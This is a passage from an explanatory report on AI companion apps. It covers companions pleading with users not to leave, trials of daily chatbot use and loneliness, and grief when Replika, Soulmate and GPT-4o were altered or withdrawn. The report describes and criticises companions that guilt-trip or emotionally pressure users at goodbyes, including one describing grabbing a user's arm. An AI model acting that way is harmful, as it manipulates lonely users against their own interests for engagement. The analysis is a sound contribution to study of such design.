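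The researchers also told each companion that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" Replika's asked what was behind the decision. Rauh and colleagues sent only one such message per app, so this is a spot check and not a replication of the audit. Still, four of the five apps had not been in the audit, and a different team found similar behaviour on most of them. A cancelled subscription also costs the operator more than a user logging off for the night.

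### Designed, learned or acted

The audit recorded the apps' messages but could not show why the apps produced them. De Freitas and colleagues list the origin of the pleas as an open question, and there are at least three plausible answers.

When a companion app pleads with a user not to leave, its operator may have asked for this. A companion's behaviour depends partly on written instructions that users never see, and these could include an order to keep the conversation going when someone tries to leave.

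Training could also produce the pleas without anyone asking for them. Suppose an operator tries out different replies and trains the next version of the companion on those after which users write the most. Every plea in the experiment drew more messages than a plain goodbye, so this training would favour pleas, and an engineer who watched only the engagement figures might never read one. This is why Hiniker and colleagues want operators to stop optimising for engagement or attachment.

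Third, the companion may be playing a part. Language models learn from human writing, and lovers in fiction seldom respond calmly when the other leaves. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and Character.ai's users create millions of characters. A character written as possessive will presumably try to stop people from leaving, for example by describing itself grabbing them by the arm.

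Role-play probably explains some of the restraint lines, but it can't explain all the pleading. Replika gives each user a single companion instead of a choice of other people's characters, and it still pleaded in 31% of cases. Advertising doesn't clearly explain the pattern either, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that pleaded. Flourish's clean record shows that a companion built on a language model can let users leave without pleading. It doesn't identify the cause, because Flourish differs from the other apps in several ways at once, including its focus on well-being, its legal form as a public benefit corporation and its lack of paid extras.

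Joshi and colleagues sensibly argue that a chatbot's manipulative line may come from the model rather than a designer's decision, but that differences between platforms indicate that design choices still underlie it. To settle the question for a particular app, someone would need to see the companion's instructions, its training goals and the results of any experiments on users. Only the operator has these, unless a regulator or court demands them.

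### Whether intent matters

Under the definition Rauh and colleagues use, an interface that benefits the designer at the user's expense is a dark pattern "regardless of designer intent". Some people will find this unfair, because manipulation ordinarily implies intent, and a company whose model learned clinginess from romance novels did not set out to manipulate anyone.

Intent should affect how harshly we judge an operator. An employee who writes "make them feel guilty for leaving" has done something worse than one who failed to check whether the app does this. But intent matters much less to what the operator must do next. If the front door of a block of flats sticks, the tenants are equally stuck whether the landlord jammed it or the wood warped in the rain. The landlord has to fix the door once he knows about it, and failing to check it doesn't excuse him.

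Operators can easily test whether their companion apps plead with users not to leave. An outside team of three sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps, and an operator could run the same test before every update. Since the results became public in 2025, the operators of popular companions have had little excuse for not checking. An operator that finds pleas in half of its companion's replies and leaves them there has chosen to keep them, wherever they came from.

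Operators can't be expected to prevent every plea. Joshi and colleagues point out that attempts to tune a model's behaviour do not always succeed, and a system that generates every line afresh will occasionally produce a bad one. A few pleas in 1,000 goodbyes would be a fault to work on, but PolyBuzz's 118 in 200 would be hard to excuse as bad luck.

A more serious objection is that some users come to a companion partly to be missed when they leave, and that a host cheerfully indifferent to every goodbye would be a poor friend. But a host can be warm to users without pressing them to stay. "Good night, I enjoyed this" is affectionate and asks for nothing, whereas "before you go" calls for another message. Operators could make the first kind of reply the default and let adults switch on more dramatic characters, in line with Joshi and colleagues' recommendation that users opt in to simulated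 emotion.

Recognising a goodbye is not difficult, since the researchers did it fairly accurately with a list of 60 phrases. The list would sometimes be wrong during role-play, when a character says farewell but the user wants the scene to continue. An app could allow for this by letting a dramatic character protest once. If the user says goodbye again, as three-quarters of those who wrote back to Jessie did, the character should let them go.

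## Trials of daily conversation with an AI companion

The people who said goodbye to Jessie had known her for 15 minutes, but many users talk to a companion every day for months. Several research teams have studied shorter periods of daily use by randomly assigning people to chat with an AI every day for one to four weeks. They assigned people randomly because those who choose a companion may be lonelier to begin with, so simply comparing them with everyone else would make the companion seem responsible for loneliness it did not cause. The trials suggest that a chat usually eases loneliness for a while, but the relief does not build up over weeks.

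### Relief after each chat

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) reported the most encouraging results in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In their one-week trial, 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day to a friendly companion built on GPT-4, while a control group of 362 people only answered questions about their loneliness once a day. Among the people who chatted, average loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small. Loneliness fell after all seven sessions, most sharply on the first day.

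The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day, because people arrived at later sessions no less lonely than the control group. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat, while the control group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness also fell over the week in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day among those who chatted and 1.4 in the control group. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins themselves caring.

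The team's single-session experiments help explain the immediate relief. In one, 15 minutes with an AI reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes of texting with a stranger, whereas 15 minutes of doing nothing increased it. The groups were small (54 people talked to an AI and 46 to a person) because the researchers excluded about half their recruits, mostly for failing a comprehension question. A larger experiment with 1,381 people compared three chatbots. The companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant by 2.1, while a bot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. Feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than its competence did.

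People who are asked about their loneliness before and after chatting with a kind machine can probably guess what the researchers hope to find. In a further experiment, the team therefore asked about loneliness only after the chat. Those who had talked to the companion still scored lower (25.6) than those who had used the limited bot (36.9), so guesswork is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Two to four weeks

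The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the university tested whether an AI friend could ease new students' loneliness as much as another student could. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The AI, which the researchers had designed to be an ideal friend, did no better than the journal.

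Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no overall benefit or harm after three weeks. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and used screenshots to check compliance. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, relationships or "social health", which was measured by a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with one's social life. Playing word games is a more demanding comparison than the control task in De Freitas's study, which took barely a minute a day.

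This trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it would miss an effect of 0.20 standard deviations about three times in four. The UBC trial, which divided 296 students among three groups, had a similar problem, but its result is more informative because the trial did detect a benefit from texting a person.

These results are compatible with the relief that De Freitas and colleagues found. They asked people how they felt immediately after a chat, whereas the longer trials measured whether people's lives had become less lonely. Each chat could make someone feel better for a while without making them less lonely over time.

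### Wanting a companion without benefiting from it

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the AI encouraged a relationship. They also chose at random whether each person discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the AI could remember earlier conversations.

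Kirk and colleagues controlled the AI's warmth with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers can add a steering vector to those numbers to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. This vector was trained to produce jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. Adding the full vector (+1) made the model very warm, subtracting it (−1) made it cold and formal, and at zero the model behaved normally. This gave the researchers finer control than written instructions would, and users couldn't undo the setting through conversation.

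The table compares all the warm settings with all the cold ones. The first five rows use 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Effect of a warm model compared with a cold one |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the conversation | +7.4 points |
| How helpful they found it | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
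| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Emotional health here combines depression, anxiety and general well-being, while social health combines loneliness and contact with other people. The estimates rule out benefits of more than about 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.10 for social health. Warmth made people more attached and more interested in AI companionship, but it didn't noticeably improve their emotional or social health. Everyone in the comparison talked to an AI, so it can't show how either kind of model compares with having no AI.

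Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure people get from something, and "wanting", the urge to have more of it. The two normally go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. In the trial, the warm models' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as people tired of them and grew to like the cold ones. But sadness at the end of conversations increased by about 1.9 points a week across all the models, and slightly faster with the warm ones.

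The evidence that wanting grows is weaker than the evidence that liking fades. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI, and some sadness at the end of a month-long routine is normal. The extra rise with warm models only just reached statistical significance.

The researchers also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. A quarter of people would have shown this pattern if each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down at the toss of a coin, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the warm model also discussed emotional topics, which is closest to how people use a companion app, the figure was one in 11.

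After a month, people who had discussed personal matters with the AI scored slightly lower on emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who had discussed politics, although they relied on the AI more. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than causing direct harm. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed their feelings every weekday. The people who had discussed politics did better than both groups. The comparison between studies is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

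A user's opinion of a companion is a poor guide to its benefits. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores were no better. Replika users also reported a stronger wish for company and support than word-game players after one week and after two, but this difference had disappeared by the third week. That wish might have led some people to call a friend and others to open the app again.

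Daily use doesn't always become a habit, however. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that in a follow-up four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Many of the people assigned to Replika had presumably never wanted a companion.

### How attachment carries over to a new bot

People who already use AI companions may respond differently. Hwang and colleagues recruited users of Replika and Character.ai for four weekly chats with an ordinary language model. The model had a short instruction to listen and respond, and it could refer back to earlier chats. It had no avatar or invented personality.

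In the first week, people rated the bot much like their own companions on many questions, probably because they brought their expectations with them. In the second week, the ratings fell, and the gap between the bot and their own companions widened on 16 of 22 measures. The ratings then recovered. By the fourth week, attachment to the bot was only 0.24 points below attachment to people's own companions on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. But people still felt their own companion was more special, by 0.81 points, and expected to miss it more, by 0.64 points.

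Part of this recovery may be due to dropout. The number of participants fell from 110 in the first week to 84 in the fourth, and less engaged people were more likely to leave, which would raise the later averages. The study also had no control group, so it can't show that talking to the bot caused attachment. It does suggest that an operator can't prevent attachment among experienced users just by removing the avatar and backstory. Users who saw the bot as more capable of thinking and acting, and who engaged with it more, tended to be more attached.

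### Heavy use and use that people choose

Most trial participants talked to an AI for only a few minutes a day, because a researcher had asked them to, while the people clinicians and parents worry about use companions for hours by choice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about heavier use. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

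Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did the time people spent socialising. Everyone used a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain either change. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and compulsive use. Time spent was most strongly linked to dependence, although the average dependence score after the first week was only 1.45 on a five-point scale.

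The researchers didn't assign people to heavy use, so these links may not be causal. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more, which would make the chatbot look harmful in the analysis.

Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, and those with the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. For a given amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but these advantages faded among the heaviest users. The comparison at equal use should give operators little reassurance, because the expressive voice itself makes people talk for longer.

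*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on the effects of abstaining from AI assistants, among people willing to give them up for $40 a week. Those who abstained became less lonely and had more contact with others. This is important evidence because it concerns AI that people had already chosen to build into their lives. But the study dealt with common AI assistants rather than companions, so some of the benefit may have come from asking a colleague a question instead of a chatbot. The people most attached to an AI would probably also refuse to give it up for $40 a week, so the study may have missed them.

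*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran for much longer and followed people who had chosen a companion. It surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, 108 of whom had stopped using it. People spent less time with others in person if they used the app more intensively, sought companionship from it or confided in it more, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

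Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that companions displace human company, but the links are weak. Use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with about 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each standard deviation less of that time was associated with well-being 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations. They also measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether users withdrew from friends because of the app or turned to the app because their friends had moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't take the second survey, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Those who did take it had been less intensive users and had reported lower well-being at the start.

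### What surveys can show

Surveys measure how many people use AI companions better than they measure how those people feel. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few can have relied on AI alone.

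It's easy to produce this link between AI friendship and loneliness without AI affecting anybody. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely. Half of the lonely ones make friends with an AI, compared with a fifth of the other 800:

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have an AI friend | 100 | 160 | 38% |
| Have no AI friend | 100 | 640 | 14% |

People with an AI friend are now nearly three times as likely to be lonely, although the AI has not changed anyone's feelings. Even if the AI stopped 20 of its 100 lonely users from being lonely, 31% of users would still be lonely, more than twice the share among everyone else. A survey with these numbers could not show whether the product was harmful, useless or helpful.

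Lonely people probably seek out AI companions. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's app reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Using a companion could still make lonely people lonelier, but much of the gap in Gallup's figures may have existed before people started using the apps.

Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey reported in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (October 2026). That figure includes children who have used one only once, for help with schoolwork. Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of American teenagers, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that roughly three-quarters had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The trials described above tested adults, including first-term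 university students, so they offer little reassurance about 11-year-olds.

### Which users and designs need more care

It is reasonable to pay attention to heavy users even though the evidence is correlational. If long use makes people lonelier, they need help cutting down, and if loneliness leads to long use, they may need help anyway. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence among people who had used companion apps before and among those who trusted the chatbot more, while people who tended to form strong attachments finished the month lonelier. An operator can't easily observe a user's attachment style, but it knows how many hours they spend in the app. It could use this to suggest a break or ask how things are going, without cutting off someone who may have nobody else to talk to.

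The evidence on design choices is clearest for warmth. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of +0.5, while the warmest model put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28 and that models had been getting warmer each year. Operators often choose between versions of a model by asking people which reply they prefer, which favors warmth that people enjoy in a first conversation but tire of by the twentieth.

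A better test would last at least a month and measure users' loneliness before each chat, when any lasting benefit from earlier ones should be visible. Memory seems to matter less than many people would expect. People noticed when the model had access to past conversations, but this had little effect on most outcomes. A month of short chats may be too brief for shared history to matter much, and memory could become more important in a relationship that lasts years.

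These findings are not a good reason to take companions away from lonely people. The UBC researchers found each student a willing partner to text, but most lonely people can't find one in the middle of the night. For someone who is ill or housebound, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be sitting alone, which made people lonelier in De Freitas's experiment. Half an hour of relief is worth having even if the person needs another conversation the next day. An operator can honestly advertise that relief, but the trials don't support claiming that its companion cures loneliness.

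### From private chat to hosts with an audience

All these trials tested private conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about AI streamers, presenters and sales hosts. The immediate relief seems to depend on feeling heard, but a radio host can't hear its listeners, and Neuro-sama answers only a small fraction of her viewers. Her audience may get less relief than companion users do, and perhaps form weaker attachments. Nearly all the fans in Ye's survey said that her streams relaxed them, but this is closer to a rating taken straight after a chat than to a measure of loneliness a month later.

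The decline in liking is more likely to carry over to AI hosts, since novelty wears off in most kinds of entertainment. An operator that judged a new host by its first week of ratings could overestimate its lasting appeal, just as one that judged a companion by its first conversation would.

A livestream also offers the company of other viewers, which none of the companions in these trials did. The UBC students felt less lonely after texting a stranger in the same position. Fans who meet in a stream's chat might benefit similarly. If so, a trial of AI streamers would need to separate the effect of the host from the effect of the other viewers, which it could do by hiding the chat from some participants.

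## When a companion is altered or shut down

Unlike people who join a trial of an AI companion, those who choose one for themselves don't know in advance when it will end. Between 2023 and 2026, the operators of Replika, Soulmate and ChatGPT each altered or withdrew a companion that many users were attached to.

### Replika turns cold

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Replika's operator, Luka, tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play, which it sold to subscribers, for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that users wrote on Reddit of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and that moderators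 posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

The study covered 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. People were also posting four times as much, so the share of negative posts is a fairer measure, and it rose from about 25% to 38%. No similar rise occurred at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. Posts that mentioned mental health problems went from 4 in 3,072 to 63 in 9,721, a large increase but still under 1%. Some of the anger was ordinary consumer complaint, since posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

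De Freitas and colleagues attribute much of the distress to "identity discontinuity", the feeling that a companion is no longer the same individual. They tested this by asking users of companion apps, 320 in one experiment and 302 in another, to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion.

| Imagined update | Mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
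| No change | 8 |
| No change, with an option to go back | 16 |
| The companion turns cold | 51 |
| The companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| No change | 14 |
| The companion understands language better | 21 |
| The companion can now love hundreds of other users too | 40 |

When the companion had turned cold, the option to go back to the earlier version reduced mourning by about a quarter. When nothing had changed, the same option slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. People who felt that the companion had become someone else tended to mourn more, which fits the researchers' explanation. But the updates were imaginary, and people may predict their own grief badly.

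In a separate survey, which Replika's chief executive helped to distribute, 120 users imagined losing various things for good. They expected to mourn Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite video-game character (55) or brand (47). They expected to be no more disappointed at losing Replika than at losing their favourite app. The two losses differed in the grief users expected, so it would be wrong to treat these users as customers annoyed about a missing feature.

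### Soulmate closes

Some people who left Replika after the change moved to Soulmate, a smaller app with a few thousand active users. In September 2023 they learned that its owner had been sold and that they had a week left with their companions, as Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Users posted memorials on Reddit, and one set up a support group on Zoom.

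In the days before and after the closure, Banks asked 58 users open-ended questions about the loss and how they were coping. Most described it as a death, literally or metaphorically. Many planned for the end with their companions, and most saved the persona to recreate it on another platform. A few people were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University's School of Information Studies. Banks worries that people may grieve without support because those around them don't recognise the loss.

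Two users in Al-Sibai's article made opposite choices. Mike Hepp rebuilt his companion, Sam, in an app called Kindroid, with a backstory in which Sam took shelter there after a hurricane destroyed Soulmate's offices. He felt they had picked up where they left off. A woman who goes by Hilary Coyote asked her companion, Allur, whether she should copy it elsewhere. It told her not to, and she held a mourning ritual the day before the app closed. Fifty-eight volunteers are not enough to show how common either choice is, but both users needed the week's notice to make theirs.

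### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the old model for most users. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some people had given GPT-4o a name and treated it as a friend or partner. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one user who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another regretted not having had a chance to say goodbye. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers only, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

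The subscribers who got GPT-4o back could not count on talking to it. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It explained that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is probably still hundreds of thousands of people. If the figure includes free users, who could not select the model, it also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could.

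Lai studied the first withdrawal through 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, with some doing both. Of the 31 posts that described losing the choice of model with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. Lai infers that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. This is plausible, but 31 posts is a very small sample, and someone who writes about being forced is likely to mention rights in the same post.

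Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only part of that coding, on a sample of 200. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Of those that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, 42% for access to the model and 1% for compensation. Posting peaked around the final withdrawal, even though users had two weeks' notice, compared with almost none in August. The number of posts is a better measure of organised protest than of distress, but it doesn't suggest that two weeks' notice satisfied people.

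A systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), found only 14 studies of dependency or grief among people whose companions had changed or disappeared. The reviewers conclude that these events are associated with separation distress and depressive symptoms, but they don't claim to have established cause and effect. They compare the grief to that which follows a breakup.

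### How this differs from a streamer's retirement

Human streamers retire too, but little research seems to exist on how their fans cope. The closest evidence is about television characters, such as those in *Neighbours*, whose departure can also cause grief.

Losing a companion differs from losing a streamer in some ways that are fairly clear without a study. A retiring streamer can explain the decision, and most fans accept that a tired person may stop working. Agencies that manage VTubers often call a departure a "graduation" and hold a farewell stream, where thousands of fans can be sad together. The old recordings usually stay online. A companion's user loses a private relationship, and often nobody else knew the companion. Unlike a retired streamer, a companion can also come back the next morning with the same face and refuse to talk about what it and the user discussed the day before,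 which is roughly what Replika's users experienced.

Losing a companion may not always be worse than losing a human streamer. Hepp's account suggests that some users can recover much of what they lost by rebuilding the companion in another app, which a fan can't do with a streamer.

### Relationships without an end and products with one

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when a companion never leaves and when it suddenly disappears. They diagram how causes lead to a trait of the companion and how that trait leads to harms. They define a companion as harming someone if the person is worse off than they would be with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one.

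Knox and colleagues say AI companions have an "absence of natural endpoints". Human friendships fade when people move away, change or die, but software doesn't age, and an operator earns more if the user never leaves. They add that companies with short design cycles rarely see how a relationship develops over years, and tend to give users what they want now, even if those users would rather want something else. Their example is handing a cigarette to somebody who is trying to quit. A user may then feel unable to stop, out of guilt or concern for the companion. They quote a Replika user who stopped chatting for a day after realising that the companion's existence seemed to depend on the conversations. In the researchers' diagram, such a commitment reduces the user's autonomy and takes time away from other people.

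The other trait is "vulnerability to product sunsetting", where "sunsetting" is the industry's word for ending support. A companion depends on servers that somebody has to pay for, and operators fail or change strategy. There are no standards for moving a companion elsewhere and no settled customs for closing one down. The proposed harms are grief, deception, money and effort spent on rescue attempts and, in the worst case, suicide. The problem is older than language models. In Japan, owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs held mourning ceremonies after the company stopped repairing them.

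Knox and colleagues say openly that their arrows are hypotheses. Research on Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o supports some of them.

| Proposed link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A sudden change of personality causes grief | Experiments with imagined updates, and forum posts before and after a real one |
| A shutdown causes grief | Users' own accounts, with no comparison group |
| Users spend effort trying to rescue a companion | Users' accounts from several platforms |
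| Operators avoid endings because endings cost money | Conjecture, though pleas to stay do prolong conversations |
| A relationship without an end reduces autonomy and human contact | Conjecture, with some reports of guilt |
| A shutdown leads to suicide | Conjecture |

The link to deception seems doubtful. Knox and colleagues define deception as wilful misrepresentation, but their example is a user who discovers that company decisions shaped the relationship. The user was deceived only if the operator hid that influence or promised that the companion would always be there.

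One of the two traits is also a reason to give companions an ending, while the other is a reason to fear endings. How people take an ending probably depends a lot on who chooses it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read about 800 Reddit posts on the subject and found more closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. This is only a pattern in the posts, and it has exceptions. A married man who uninstalled his app because it was taking him away from his family wrote that he felt empty and broken.

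### What an operator owes at the end

The fullest proposal for ending a service well comes from mental health care. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) draw on the final phase of psychotherapy, when therapist and client review their progress and prepare to part. They classify endings by whether the operator planned them and whether it warned users. OpenAI planned its first withdrawal of GPT-4o but gave users almost no warning, which is hard to excuse because the company knew the date. Kelly and colleagues also treat it as an ending when a companion stays online with a different personality, which they call "zombie AI". Nobody has tested their proposals on companion apps.

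Giving users notice of a closure is the easiest duty to justify. Soulmate's users had a week's notice. According to Vaizle (2025), Dot, a small companion app, announced on 5 September 2025 that it would close a month later, and stopped selling subscriptions before then. When new Chinese rules took effect on 15 July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen shut its companion features the same day, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Sixth Tone reports. If a small app can give a month's notice, that seems a fair minimum for any closure that isn't an emergency. Operators should also stop accepting new users as soon as they announce a closure, so that nobody new grows attached to a companion that is about to disappear.

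A gradual close is harder to design. Kelly and colleagues suggest tapering, which could mean shorter or less frequent conversations. The companion should stay the same until the end, with less time available each week. The experiment with a cold companion suggests that making it less affectionate so that users drift away would cause the grief this was meant to prevent. Adults who would rather have full access until the last day should probably be able to choose that, since no evidence shows that tapering works better.

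Users should also be able to export their conversations and any description they wrote of the companion's character. This takes little effort and lets people decide whether to rebuild the companion or just keep a record. An export won't include the model that produced the replies, and *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) notes that people who move a companion to another app may doubt that it is still the same one. Exporting can also prolong the distress. One person in Poonsiriwong's study kept loading old conversations into new systems, watched the companion "die" again each time and could not stop. Operators should warn users about this risk, but it doesn't justify withholding their own words from them.

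The operator should explain the change truthfully, in its own name, and say whether it is permanent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a loss was reversible often got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, whereas those who saw it as final were more likely to reflect and move on. An operator that tries to calm customers by hinting that a companion may return could therefore make things worse for them. A companion also shouldn't announce that it has decided to leave, because users could mistake a business decision for a rejection. Hepp's hurricane was harmless because he wrote the story himself and knew it was fiction. OpenAI's launch demonstration for GPT-5 was more questionable, because it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which was unkind to people who thought they were losing a friend.

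The last possible duty is not to charge people for keeping a persona available. Old models cost money to run, and a subscriber who goes on paying the usual price has no obvious complaint. But when an operator withdraws a companion from everyone and then returns it only to those who pay, the threatened loss becomes a reason to subscribe. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 had this effect on free users, although the company was reacting to protests and there is no evidence that it planned to sell subscriptions this way. A reasonable rule would be that nobody pays more during the notice period than before it, and that exports are free. Requiring companies to run every persona for free forever would mostly discourage them from offering free companions.

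A bankrupt operator can't honour any of these duties unless it has set money aside. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to keep the servers running, or a contract that requires the company to release its code if it closes. Either might suit an app of Soulmate's size. Large developers would surely resist releasing a model like GPT-4o, partly because competitors could use it.

### When the old persona is the problem

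An operator sometimes has to change a companion because it is hurting people, and the users who love it most may be among them. According to Wu, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, in which case their protests would be a symptom of the problem rather than a reason to keep the model.

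This is partly true, since the warm models in Kirk's trial increased attachment without improving people's health. But it doesn't fully answer the protesters. An operator could use the same reasoning to dismiss every complaint from an attached user as further evidence of harm. Many of the posts were also about work or how OpenAI had handled the change.

Safety can justify changing a companion without notice, but the company should usually still explain the change afterwards. Luka had to answer a regulator's order, and if it could not reliably tell adults from children, removing erotic role-play for everyone may have been the only quick solution. It could still have told users on the same day what it had removed and why, and that their companions had not lost interest in them. When there is no time for a gradual close, Kelly and colleagues recommend a similar short message that explains the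 reason, acknowledges that distress is normal and points to other support, with extra help for people at risk of suicide.

Even a smaller intervention, such as moving an emotional conversation to a more careful model, can feel to the user as though a friend has left at the worst moment, though it may well protect someone in a crisis. Telling the user in one line that a different model is now answering, and why, would make the switch less confusing.

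It makes sense to let users return to an earlier version when only the style has changed, such as the tone of voice. Operators shouldn't offer this if the earlier version encouraged self-harm, even to quiet a protest. They should specify which kind of change they are making, since they could easily label a cost cut as "safety". In its January 2026 notice about retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI mentioned low usage and better replacements but not emotional reliance. If reliance was part of the reason, OpenAI should have told the people who relied on the model most.

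The conflict is sharpest with children. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old user's suicide, and some users described the ban as "absolute hell", as Poonsiriwong and colleagues report. Their distress was a reason to give them a way to say goodbye and someone to talk to, but not to keep the chats open, because a companion could easily harm a child who can't bear to lose it.

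## Companion chatbot laws in the United States

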